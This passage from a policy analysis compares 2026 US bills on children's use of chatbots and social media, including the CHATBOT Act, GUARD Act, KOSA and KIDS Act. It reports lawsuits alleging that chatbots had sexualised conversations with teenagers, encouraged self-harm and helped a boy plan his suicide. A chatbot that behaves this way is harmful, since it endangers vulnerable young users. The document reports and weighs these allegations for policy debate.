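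Cruz's six weeks ended without a combined package. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026), dated 28 April, reported on the CHATBOT Act, a bill by Cruz and Schatz about children's use of AI chatbots. On 27 April, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) had introduced a separate AI bill based on the work of a 2024 House task force. On 12 May, the latest date the six weeks could have ended, The Washington Times (2026) reported that Cruz had not said whether the bills his committee planned to mark up would be combined.

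## The CHATBOT Act and its stricter rival, April 2026

Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act on 28 April 2026 to let parents control how their children use AI chatbots. Two days later, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a stricter competing bill, Hawley's GUARD Act, which would bar everyone under 18 from using companion chatbots. Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths were pressing for action. Some had testified to a Judiciary subcommittee the previous September, and several had sued the chatbot companies.

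### The lawsuits against chatbot companies

Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who had written to legislators against the moratorium, filed the first of a group of lawsuits against Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Fortune (2026) reported that her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after sexualised conversations with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot. In another case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that killing one's parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The families' claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability.

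In January 2026 the companies and Character.AI's two founders agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas, according to CNN reporter Duffy. The filings contain no admission of liability, and no jury will decide whether the chatbots caused the harm in those cases.

Matthew and Maria Raine's suit is about ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Their son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for homework, and the family told Fox News that it gradually became his confidant. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a release from Tech Justice Law, which litigates against technology companies, sets out the central allegation that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and helped him plan his death. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) treats ChatGPT as a product, claiming that its design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn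 of the danger. The plaintiffs in the Los Angeles trial made similar arguments about social media.

OpenAI denied blame and argued, among other things, that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Metz reported for Bloomberg. After the Raines sued, OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT, including an alert to parents when the company determines that a teenager may be in distress.

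California's Judicial Council assigned to a single San Francisco court suits over GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law helped file another suit there over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering.

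These are one side's allegations, and a suicide rarely has a single cause. But the families describe similar harm from companion chatbots and a general-purpose one, and the two Senate bills treat those products differently.

On 29 April, the day before the Judiciary Committee's vote, the Raines, Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, wrote to the chairmen and senior Democrats of the Judiciary and Commerce committees, including Cruz. More than 400 parents signed, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group. They asked for the GUARD Act and objected to "proposals that seek to place most of the burdens on kids and parents". They did not name the CHATBOT Act, Axios noted, but Cruz had introduced it the day before and it relies heavily on parents.

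### What the CHATBOT Act would require

Cruz's co-sponsors were two Democrats, Schatz and Adam Schiff of California, and a Republican, John Curtis of Utah. Courts had blocked many state laws on children's online safety on First Amendment grounds, and committee staff told Axios that they wanted a law that would survive such challenges. The staff also said that AI companies had seen the bill and that they expected to make changes.

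As introduced, before the committee amended it in August, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) applies to public websites and apps that provide an AI chatbot as their "primary function". ChatGPT and Character.AI would clearly qualify. A chatbot inside a social media app probably would not, which is a large gap in a bill about children. The bill also exempts educational products and chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as customer service.

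Under the bill, a company that knows a user is under 13 must require a family account. If it knows that someone opening an account is a teenager, defined as aged 13 to 17, it must notify a parent, get the parent's verifiable consent, and offer a family account. The parent can decline the family account and still let the teenager use the chatbot. If a parent later withdraws consent, the company must disable the teenager's account.

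A family account would let a parent:

- limit the time the child spends on the chatbot;
- switch off rewards for frequent use, notifications, purchases, and messages the chatbot sends unprompted;
- have the app display a label stating that the chatbot is AI, and choose how often it appears;
- limit how long the chatbot can use the child's earlier messages and personal data before deleting them from its memory;
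- read a full record of the child's conversations, with tools for analysing them in bulk;
- get an alert when the child tries to get around the time limit or other account settings.

Each control would start at its most protective setting. The bill does not define "most protective", and for a time limit the phrase could literally mean zero minutes. A parent with a family account could change the setting, but the bill fixes it in place for a teenager without a family account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the law, or a court would therefore have to find a more sensible reading.

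*Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, promises the most protective safeguards for teenagers without a family account, but the bill's text does not fix the limit on memory for them. It does fix the time limit, the AI label, and the settings for rewards, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages. These teenagers' parents would also not get access to their conversations.

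The memory limit is the bill's most unusual idea. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *CHATBOT Act* (2026), says that long conversations increase the risk of "chatbot drift", in which a chatbot departs from its intended behaviour. Deleting earlier messages might reduce that risk, which would be relevant to a case like Adam Raine's. The summary also says that the limits would not affect how well the chatbot works. The bill is more realistic, since it requires companies to offer parents several preset levels that trade some of the chatbot's effectiveness for protection.

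The bill mostly lets parents turn manipulative features off, or leave them off, although its sponsors also describe it as limiting those features. A parent could switch rewards back on for a ten-year-old. More seriously, given the lawsuits, the bill sets no rules for what a chatbot may say to a child about suicide or sex. A company would have to alert parents when a child tried to get around the time limit, but not when the child talked about suicide. OpenAI had already added its own distress alerts.

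The advertising rule, which parents could not waive, would bar companies from using the personal data of anyone they know to be under 18 to target advertisements. Companies could still match an advertisement to the user's latest message, so a teenager who asked about acne could see one for skin cream.

### Knowledge, enforcement and state law

All these duties depend on what the company knows about a user's age. Under the bill, a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor if it actually knows or if objective circumstances fairly imply that it does. The FTC or a state attorney general would have to consider all the evidence, including whether a reasonable person would have known. Companies would not have to verify ages or collect any information about age that they don't already collect in the normal course of business. If they chose to collect more to comply, they could use it only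 for that purpose.

The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The penalties are those in the FTC Act, and the bill gives no dollar figure. State attorneys general could also sue, but only over the sections on family accounts and parental consent, so only the FTC could enforce the advertising ban. If the FTC had already sued a company over a violation, a state could not sue that company over it until the FTC's case ended. Mollenkamp pointed out in *Family accounts would be mandated for kids in chatbots bill* that families could not sue under the bill.

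The preemption clause is far narrower than Cruz's 2025 moratorium. It overrides state laws only where they conflict with the bill, and it expressly allows states to give greater protection to "children". But the bill defines a child as someone under 13, so that permission doesn't clearly extend to teenagers. Mitchell (2026), in *Hawley's AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee*, also read the permission as covering laws that protect under-13s.

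Minnesota's 2025 proposal, for example, would keep minors off recreational companion chatbots. The state could apply the ban to a 12-year-old, but if it applied it to a 15-year-old, a company could argue that Congress had left that decision to the teenager's parents. The state could answer that the laws don't conflict, since a company can obey both by refusing the teenager. The state seems to have the better argument, but adding the word "teens" to the clause would have avoided the dispute.

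The bill also orders two studies. The National Science Foundation would examine how chatbots affect young people's relationships and mental health, including the effects of excessive flattery. Its report is due within one year of enactment, although it has two years to conduct the study, apparently because of a drafting error. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on how many parents use family accounts, whether the accounts work, and when in a conversation chatbots start to drift. The main requirements would take effect a year after enactment, and the Accountability Office would have two more years to report, so Congress might not know whether the controls work until three years after passing them.

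### The GUARD Act and the vote of 30 April

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The original bill would have required all users of almost any general chatbot to prove their age. An amendment adopted at the markup limited this requirement to companion chatbots, Roll Call reported. The amendment also removed a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human, and raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000.

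| Subject | CHATBOT Act, as introduced | GUARD Act, as approved by committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services whose main function is a chatbot, for users they know are under 18 | Anyone who offers a general or companion chatbot to the public |
| Companion chatbots | No ban; parents decide | Banned for under-18s |
| Age verification | Not required | Required for all users of companion chatbots, and repeated periodically |
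| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | A label, on by default for minors; parents with a family account can switch it off | At the start of every conversation, for users of all ages |
| Criminal penalties | None | Fines of up to $250,000 per offence |

The GUARD Act's criminal offences come closest to what the bereaved families allege. A company would commit a crime if it offered a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the chatbot pressed minors to kill or injure themselves or to commit violence. Another offence covers sexually explicit conversations with minors. Both apply to general chatbots as well as companion chatbots. The original text would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely posed a risk of soliciting minors for sexual conduct, which could have exposed almost any developer to prosecution.

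The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the rules on age checks, disclosure and companions. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop such violations. They could not bring criminal cases under the bill, as the Tech Oversight Project suggested. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) also preserves any state law that protects chatbot users, whatever their age, at least as well as the bill does, so Minnesota's ban would be much more likely to survive under this bill than under Cruz's.

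The ban's reach depends on how a companion is defined. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also do at least one of two things: (1) respond to the user with lasting affection or have conversations in which the user discloses emotions, or (2) keep up a persona and present itself as a character or a sentient being. A Character.AI chatbot fits easily. ChatGPT is harder to classify because a teenager can use it both for help with algebra and to talk about despair. If the Raines' account is right, it behaved like a companion with Adam, but OpenAI could argue that an occasional emotional conversation doesn't make a general product a companion.

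The committee approved the bill 22 to 0, with several of the parents in the room. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted yes but had "questions and concerns" about data privacy and security. Blumenthal expected the industry to keep fighting the bill with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists". Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a House version the same day, according to her office's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

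### A 12-year-old and a 15-year-old

Suppose both bills are in force, and a 12-year-old and a 15-year-old each open an account with a general chatbot and another with a companion app, without giving their ages.

Under the CHATBOT Act, both users can access both products at first, since the companies have no reason to think they are minors. The 12-year-old then mentions a sixth-grade teacher and a twelfth birthday party to each chatbot. Once the evidence is strong enough that a company counts as knowing the user's age, it must require a family account before the child can continue. If a parent sets one up, the child may keep using even the companion app, with whatever limits the parent chooses.

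The 15-year-old's case shows that the bill has no clear rule for an account opened after the law takes effect by someone the company only later recognises as a teenager. A company must get parental consent before a teenager opens an account if it already knows the user's age. It must also close accounts that exist without consent when the law takes effect. If it learned a user's age later, the company would have to stop using the teenager's data for targeted advertising and could well have to apply the fixed protective settings, but it is uncertain whether it would also have to ask a parent for consent.

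Under the GUARD Act, the same rules apply to both children, but they differ by product. The companion app must verify that users are adults before admitting them, so it should turn both children away unless they use a parent's identification or an adult's account. The general chatbot can admit both without asking their age. It must tell them at the start of each conversation that it is AI, and its maker risks prosecution for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages minors to harm themselves. But the parents get no notice, time limits or record of the conversations.

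Cruz's bill therefore better protects the 12-year-old on the general chatbot, at least after the company learns the child's age. Hawley's bill gives both children more protection on the companion app. Congress could pass both bills, since a company could comply with both sets of rules.

### Would the CHATBOT Act be easy to evade?

A child could avoid Cruz's family accounts by lying about their age, or by saying nothing that gives it away. Companies might also prefer not to find out, because most of their duties begin only when they know a user is a child. Parents who wanted the GUARD Act see this as a serious weakness.

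The reply is that a company couldn't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs that a user is a child, because implied knowledge counts. Chatbot companies also have more evidence than most websites, since children tell chatbots about their schools, friends and birthdays. The companies already collect these conversations, so the FTC could use them in a case. This would work reasonably well against a company with millions of young users and many revealing chat logs. It would do less to protect a particular child in the first weeks of use, and the FTC would have to investigate before it could prove anything.

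NetChoice, the technology trade group, made almost the opposite complaint. Amy Bos told Mollenkamp that the CHATBOT Act relied on "ID gates" and on documents proving that an adult is a child's parent. This overstates the bill's requirements. The bill rules out any duty to verify ages, and companies would not have to ask for government identification to confirm a parent's consent, only make the "reasonable efforts" that the existing children's privacy law requires. Still, a company worried that a regulator might later say it should have known a user's age could choose to check everyone's.

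OpenAI disagreed with its own trade group, telling Punchbowl News that the bill was "a strong step toward a much-needed federal framework", as Mitchell reported. The supporters listed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* also include the American Federation of Teachers and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that had backed Blackburn's much tougher draft in March. Their support weakens the argument critics could make that OpenAI's endorsement confirms the bill requires little of the industry. In the committee's release, Schiff called the bill a "first step".

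### Do age checks endanger privacy and speech?

Users of companion chatbots would have to hand over personal information to prove that they are adults, and the GUARD Act would require them to do so more than once. NetChoice (2026) called this an "identity verification and surveillance regime". Bos warned that the stored data would attract criminals. The risk is greater for companion chatbots than for most services because a leak could link a person's identity to very intimate conversations.

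Hawley's bill partly addresses this. Companies could collect only the data they need, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not sell it or keep it longer than necessary. They could also rely on an age already verified by a bank, an app store or the maker of a phone's operating system, which would save many users from uploading a driving licence again. These rules would reduce the damage from a breach but could not guarantee that one won't happen.

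The speech objection is about adults as well as children. Critics such as the American Civil Liberties Union argue that people should not have to identify themselves to reach lawful speech. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, which helps the GUARD Act's supporters, but the court has not settled the question for other kinds of content, and much of what people discuss with companion chatbots isn't sexual. NetChoice has also persuaded courts to block several state age-verification laws, at least temporarily. A clause in the GUARD Act, evidently added in expectation of a challenge, would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

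Civil liberties groups also feared that children would lose access to chatbots they use for homework or customer service, according to The Record. The committee's amendment largely addressed this concern by limiting age checks to companion chatbots. But a company unsure whether its general chatbot counts as a companion might still shut out minors to be safe.

### Can parental controls harm children in abusive homes?

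Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, raised this problem in the debate over the House's own package of child-safety bills. He warned of "real world harms" when parents in abusive households have complete access to a teenager's online life. His warning applies especially to the CHATBOT Act, which would let a parent with a family account read everything. This could further endanger a teenager who asked a chatbot how to report violence at home, or who wrote about being gay in a family that would punish it. The bill has no exception allowing a company to withhold such a conversation.

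The bill's defenders can reply that family accounts are optional for teenagers, and that without one the parent can't see the conversations. But the parent makes that choice, and an abusive parent is unlikely to decline the account. The parent could also refuse consent, or withdraw it after a quarrel.

Cruz said that chatbots had left many parents "in the dark", and the lawsuits help explain why parents would want to know what their children tell chatbots. Instead of giving parents full access to every conversation, companies could alert them when a child seems to be in danger, as OpenAI says it does, and keep the rest private. Alerts can miss a crisis or reach the wrong parent, but for older teenagers they seem a better compromise than full access.

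The GUARD Act avoids the problem of chat logs because it gives parents no access to them. But it would take companion chatbots away from all teenagers, including any who use one because they have nobody safe to talk to at home.

### How much of Cruz's package this was

Cruz published the CHATBOT Act two days before the end of April, on the schedule he had given in March. It covered children's use of chatbots but left out the social media rules and general federal AI standards that people had also expected from him.

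The largest omission was the broad override of state AI laws. California's SB 53, the law on advanced models that the industry wanted Congress to override, would have remained in force, as would state laws on algorithmic discrimination.

Republican leaders could still use the bill to pass that override, which in March they had been looking to attach to a children's package. Its two Democratic sponsors and OpenAI's support made it an obvious candidate, although the text Schatz and Schiff had sponsored left most state AI laws alone.

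## The House and Senate disagree over a duty of care, May to June 2026

On 12 May 2026, Cruz promised a rally of parents at the Capitol that he would get KOSA, Blackburn's bill to put a duty of care on online platforms, through his Commerce Committee and then the Senate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Panel to Approve Youth Safety Bill Targeting Meta, Snap* (2026). Mothers who had lost children to suicide or drug overdoses led the rally, which they timed to fall near Mother's Day.

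Cruz's support mattered because KOSA had broad backing in the Senate but still had not had a markup, which was up to him to schedule. Thune and Chuck Schumer, the chamber's Republican and Democratic leaders, had introduced the bill with Blackburn and Blumenthal in 2025, and it had 76 co-sponsors by June 2026. The pledge also suggested that Cruz and Blackburn could work together again after their quarrel over the moratorium.

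The Washington Times (2026) reported that the markup would cover four bills: KOSA, the children's privacy bill COPPA 2.0, Cruz's Kids Off Social Media Act and his CHATBOT Act. Cruz left open the date and whether to combine the bills. The committee did not vote on KOSA until 5 August. Blumenthal said, "We don't need more bills. We need KOSA." He had some reason to worry about a package, since the House committee had already failed to agree on keeping under-13s off social media, which the Kids Off Social Media Act would do. None of the four bills contained the broad override of state AI laws that the White House wanted.

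### KOSA's earlier attempts

Lawmakers first introduced KOSA in the 2021–2022 Congress. On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed it together with COPPA 2.0, by 91 votes to 3. A House subcommittee had sent a different version to the full Energy and Commerce Committee that May, but the committee cancelled a markup, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). The House never passed the Senate's bill, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

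### What the Senate bill requires

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) covers social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that people under 17 use or are reasonably likely to use. It exempts email, schools, libraries, non-profit organisations and most news sites. It would probably not cover a stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT, which is not a forum where users share content with one another. This gap is notable because people kept proposing to combine the bill with AI legislation.

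A covered platform would have to take reasonable care to prevent and reduce these harms to minors:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour;
- depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose the symptoms and they are related to compulsive use;
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use;
- physical violence and severe online harassment;
- sexual exploitation and abuse;
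- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling;
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices.

The duty applies to "design features", the parts of a platform that get minors to use it more. The bill's examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, rewards for time spent, filters that alter a person's appearance, and personalised recommendations. A platform would break the duty only if a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributed to it.

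The bill does not define reasonable care. A company with evidence that its notifications were keeping teenagers awake would presumably have to address the problem, but it could choose how, for example by stopping notifications at night. The duty applies whether or not the company knows that a particular user is a minor, although that knowledge matters for other parts of the bill, including default settings and parental tools.

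Only the FTC could enforce the duty of care, so platforms' liability under it would depend on the FTC choosing to bring cases. State attorneys general could sue over the default settings, parental tools, disclosures and public reports, but the bill bars them from basing a state-law case on a violation of the duty. It also gives families no right to sue. At the May rally, Cheryl Brown, whose 16-year-old daughter died by suicide after cyberbullying, said the duty would hold platforms liable for addictive design.

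On state law, the Senate bill sets a floor and overrides only those state laws that conflict with it.

### How the KIDS Act got through the House

Republicans and Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee negotiated for months, but their talks collapsed shortly before the 5 March markup. Writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, Mortimer (2026) warned in *Statement on the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Kids' Online Safety Markup* that a child-safety bill approved on a party-line vote could not pass the Senate. The committee still approved the KIDS Act with no Democratic votes.

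The Washington Times (2026) reported that Guthrie and Pallone, the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat, announced a compromise on 22 June. It left out the duty of care that Pallone wanted, but added privacy protections for children and teenagers and a federal register of data brokers that sell minors' data. It also changed the preemption clause to allow stricter state laws, which the earlier version had barred.

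The House passed the revised bill on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Republican leaders needed Democratic support because they used a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill passed that threshold by 11 votes.

Several Democrats supported the bill but wanted it to be stronger. Kathy Castor of Florida had called the March version of KOSA a "gift to the Big Tech companies", but in June she urged the House to vote yes and hoped the Senate would adopt "a very strong bill". Kim Schrier, a paediatrician from Washington state, also spoke in favour but still called for a duty of care. Fifteen children's and medical groups wrote to support the package.

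### What the House requires instead

Instead of the duty of care, the text that the House passed would require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation and abuse; drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling; and financial harm from deceptive practices (Congressional Record, 2026). One clause rules out reading this requirement as a duty of care.

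The House list omits eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who wrote the House version of KOSA, told the chamber that the bill addressed eating disorders and self-harm content. It might do so indirectly, by limiting the features that keep teenagers scrolling, but it would not require platforms to have a policy on either.

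Under the House bill, the FTC would judge a company by its procedures, such as how well it finds and removes drug dealers. Under the Senate bill, it would also judge whether the company had designed its product with enough care. An industry source told Roll Call that companies were more used to the House's standard.

The House bill isn't weaker on every point, though:

| Subject | Senate KOSA, as introduced | KIDS Act, as passed by the House |
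|---|---|---|
| Services covered by the KOSA rules | Social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming | Platforms mainly for sharing users' content; separate rules for games |
| Knowledge that a user is a minor | Actual knowledge, or knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply | The company knew or should have known |
| Private messages | General controls on who can contact a minor | Specific controls, and alerts to parents about new contacts |
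| Deadline for answering reports of harm | 10 days for large platforms, 21 for smaller ones | 10 days for all |
| Yearly independent audit | Social platforms with more than 10 million monthly US users | All covered platforms |
| State attorneys general | Can enforce the safeguards, but not the duty of care | Can enforce the whole act |

The last row, on enforcement, matters more than the debate suggested. If the FTC stopped prioritizing children's safety, no one else could enforce the Senate's duty of care, but the states could still enforce the House's weaker rules.

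### Autoplay and a 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old has an account on a video-sharing app that plays another clip as soon as one ends. The company knows the user's age.

Both bills list autoplay as a design feature and require platforms to let minors limit such features, with the most protective available option as the default. The Senate's rule covers features that increase the time minors spend on the platform, which autoplay does. The House's rule covers features that encourage "compulsive usage", defined as use that substantially limits a major life activity. A company could argue that its autoplay doesn't encourage compulsive usage under the House bill. If that argument failed, autoplay would be off or restricted by default for minors under either bill.

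The teenager then turns autoplay on and watches until three in the morning, night after night. Under the House bill, the company has probably done enough. It must let the teenager limit their own time and let a parent see and restrict the total, but it need not reconsider autoplay. The Senate bill has similar time controls, although it is unclear whether a teenager could turn autoplay back on without a parent. Even with autoplay back on, the bill's duty of care would require the company to take reasonable steps if it could foresee that the feature contributes to compulsive use, perhaps by pausing after an hour or stopping late at night.

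So the bills are fairly close on default settings. They differ most when the defaults fail, or when a parent isn't paying attention.

### Would a duty of care suppress lawful speech?

Critics of the duty of care fear that platforms would protect themselves by removing lawful posts. A company can't easily tell which posts about dieting will contribute to an eating disorder and which will help someone recover from one. The FTC could bring a case against it for leaving up a harmful post, but not for removing a helpful one. The cautious choice is to hide the whole subject from teenagers, or from everyone if the company isn't sure which users are teenagers.

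Blackburn and Blumenthal put their reply in the bill itself. The duty applies to design features and does not require platforms to stop minors from searching for content or finding information about preventing the listed harms. No government body may enforce the duty based on a user's viewpoint. The bill leaves enforcement of the duty to the FTC, so state attorneys general cannot use it against speech they dislike.

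This reply works well for autoplay, which does the same thing whatever the video is about, so a company can limit it without judging anyone's speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), courts have found that some limits on design features don't restrict speech, which makes those limits much easier to defend.

The reply is weaker for personalised recommendations, which the Senate bill also counts as a design feature. A feed contributes to an eating disorder largely through the posts it recommends, so taking care would mean deciding which posts to show less often. The exception for searches doesn't help, because people mostly don't search for what appears in their feed. The viewpoint clause restrains only officials, so companies could still be over-cautious. A duty limited to compulsive use would avoid much of this problem but would leave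 out some of the harms that matter most to the parents.

Free-speech groups objected to the House bill even though it left out the duty of care. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said it would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet as we know it". Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the "should have known" standard. Both bills disclaim any requirement to verify ages, but Mullin expected platforms to ask for driving licences or scan faces to avoid liability for teenagers they had failed to recognise. The same worry applies, perhaps less strongly, to the Senate's knowledge standard.

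In Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), NetChoice's Zach Lilly called the House text "a real effort to improve upon" the Senate's, but thought it had the same constitutional problem. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the House that the bill's protections would last because they weren't "written to be struck down in court". That is the best argument for the narrower bill, since a duty of care protects nobody if a court suspends it before it takes effect.

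### State laws and the lawsuits against platforms

Cantwell said the House bill would let social media companies get lawsuits dismissed, including ones like those they had just lost in Los Angeles and New Mexico. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, also called the bill a shield for the industry.

The text that passed gives little support to this for the Los Angeles case. The KIDS Act overrides state laws only where they conflict with it and expressly preserves state contract, product liability and tort law, which includes negligence, the basis of the Los Angeles verdict. The Senate bill as introduced has no comparable clause about lawsuits.

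New Mexico's case is somewhat less secure, because it relied partly on the claim that Meta had misled users, and the clause does not mention consumer protection law. Pallone told the House that the language was meant to let such cases continue, including those based on consumer protection or a duty of care. A court may consider that statement but does not have to follow it. New Mexico could also point to the clause that lets states give minors greater protection.

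The Congressional Research Service described the KIDS Act as a "federal floor". The bill lets states pass stricter laws, including on chatbots used by minors, which was a setback for the Republican leaders who had hoped to pass preemption of state AI laws through a children's package. Congress could still override other state AI laws, but it would have to write and negotiate a separate provision.

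### The House's rules for chatbots

The package contains two bills on chatbots. The SAFE BOTs Act applies when a company knows or should have known that a user is under 17. Its chatbot would have to:

- disclose that it is AI in the first conversation, and again whenever the minor asks;
- give details of a crisis hotline when the minor brings up suicide;
- suggest a break after three hours of continuous use;
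- not claim to be a licensed professional, such as a therapist.

The company would also need reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol. The AWARE Act gives the FTC a year to publish teaching materials for parents, teachers and minors on using chatbots safely. Another part of the package orders a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health.

Roll Call listed chatbots among the products that would get new parental controls under the House bill, but the chatbot provisions contain none. They are almost the reverse of Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which gives parents many controls but has no rule on suicide. The House bill's hotline requirement fills part of that gap. But the bill doesn't require companies to have any other policy on suicide, so a chatbot could give out the number and then continue the same conversation. The GUARD Act's criminal penalties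 would address that conduct more directly.

### Age checks by app stores

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the App Store Accountability Act by 26 votes to 23 in March, on the same day it approved the KIDS Act, according to its *Full Committee Markup Recap*. The bill would require app stores to link the account of any user under 18 to a parent's account and would bar minors from downloading apps without a parent's consent, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 3149*. John James, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the bill, and Mike Lee of Utah led the Senate version.

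An age check at the app store could spare families from proving a child's age to each app separately. If the store passed the information on, companies would also find it harder to claim they didn't know a user was a child.

But ACT | The App Association (2026), a trade group for developers, objected that small companies would have to collect and store sensitive data about their users' ages. The group called the proposal "Meta's" bill. Social media companies would benefit if Apple and Google checked more users' ages. ACT preferred a rival bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act, which the committee had left out of its markup.

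The package the House passed in June did not include the app-store bill. The Senate's KOSA would order a study of age checks built into devices or operating systems but would not require them.

### Where COPPA 2.0 stood

The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026, as Senator Edward Markey's office announced that day (*Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage*, 2026). Nextgov wrongly dates the passage to 16 March. According to the legislative tracker CongressDocket, the House received the bill on that date and held it without sending it to a committee.

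The existing law, from 1998, restricts what companies may do with the personal data of children under 13. The Senate bill would extend the restrictions to teenagers aged 13 to 16, who could consent to the collection of their own data. It would also limit how much data companies may collect.

The House put its own version of COPPA 2.0 into the KIDS Act. Guthrie said this version would require a parent's consent for children under 14 and extend privacy protections to everyone under 18. Each chamber had now approved only its own version. COPPA 2.0 was much closer to becoming law than KOSA, because the two chambers agreed on its main idea. But by including it in the KIDS Act, the House had tied its version to the dispute over the duty of care.

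### "Dead in the Senate"

Blumenthal rejected the House compromise on the day Guthrie and Pallone announced it. He said the new version was "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Four days later he and Cantwell asked the House to delay its vote. He feared that once the House passed a weaker bill, lobbyists would exploit the confusion between two similarly named measures.

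Blackburn also made the duty of care a condition. Without it, she said, technology companies would go on "putting profit before the safety of our children". She was then in talks with the White House, which would later offer to back KOSA as part of a deal on AI.

Texas lawmakers had already made the same demand of Cruz. After the letter from 20 state senators in March, 64 members of the Texas House wrote to him and Cornyn in April. Both groups were bipartisan, and Shelby Slawson, a Republican, led the House members. In *More Texas Lawmakers Call for Stronger Protections Against AI*, Mitchell (2026) reported that the House members repeated the senators' requests on the duty of care and preemption. The senators' letter also said that 38 state attorneys general supported the Senate version.

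The June compromise largely met the Texans' request on preemption by letting states pass stricter laws, but it did not address the duty of care. Cruz had promised in May to pass KOSA and to work with the House, and it had become hard to do both. By the end of June he had not set a date for the markup, and Cantwell said she and others were "worried" that he might put the KIDS Act on the agenda.

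## The offer to trade state AI laws for child-safety laws, June to July 2026

While House Republicans were finishing the KIDS Act, the White House was negotiating a different deal with Blackburn. The White House would back the Senate's KOSA, including the duty of care, and two other measures she wanted. In return, Congress would override some state AI laws. The administration had already tried twice to get such an override and failed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed the talks on 8 June.

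Four days earlier, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had published a House draft that would also override some state AI laws, but in exchange for federal safety rules on the most advanced AI models.

### The terms of the deal

Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, said the senator was leading the negotiation. In a statement quoted in *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026), Cook said the package included age checks, the Senate's text of KOSA and the NO FAKES Act.

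The NO FAKES Act would let people sue over unauthorised AI replicas of themselves. For example, a singer could sue a company that cloned their voice for an advertisement. The TAKE IT DOWN Act already makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes, but it does not cover cases like the singer's.

Two sources told The Daily Signal (*Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*) that the age checks would come from the App Store Accountability Act, which would require a parent's consent before a minor can download an app. The House left the bill out of its own package later that month.

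The terms of the override were much vaguer. Cook said it was "not blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Blackburn's office called it "subject-matter" preemption. She had still not introduced a bill by 21 July, so outsiders had only these descriptions. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) gives the length of the override as three years, but Axios, which it cites, gives that figure for the House draft.

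Few people seem to have had a say in the terms. The White House told Axios only that it "continues to proactively engage across government and industry". It was due to meet AI companies that week, but to discuss testing models under a new executive order, not the offer. House leaders were working on a children's package without a duty of care. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* took this as a sign that they were not yet aligned with the Senate. Children's safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws at all, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

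### What each side would give up

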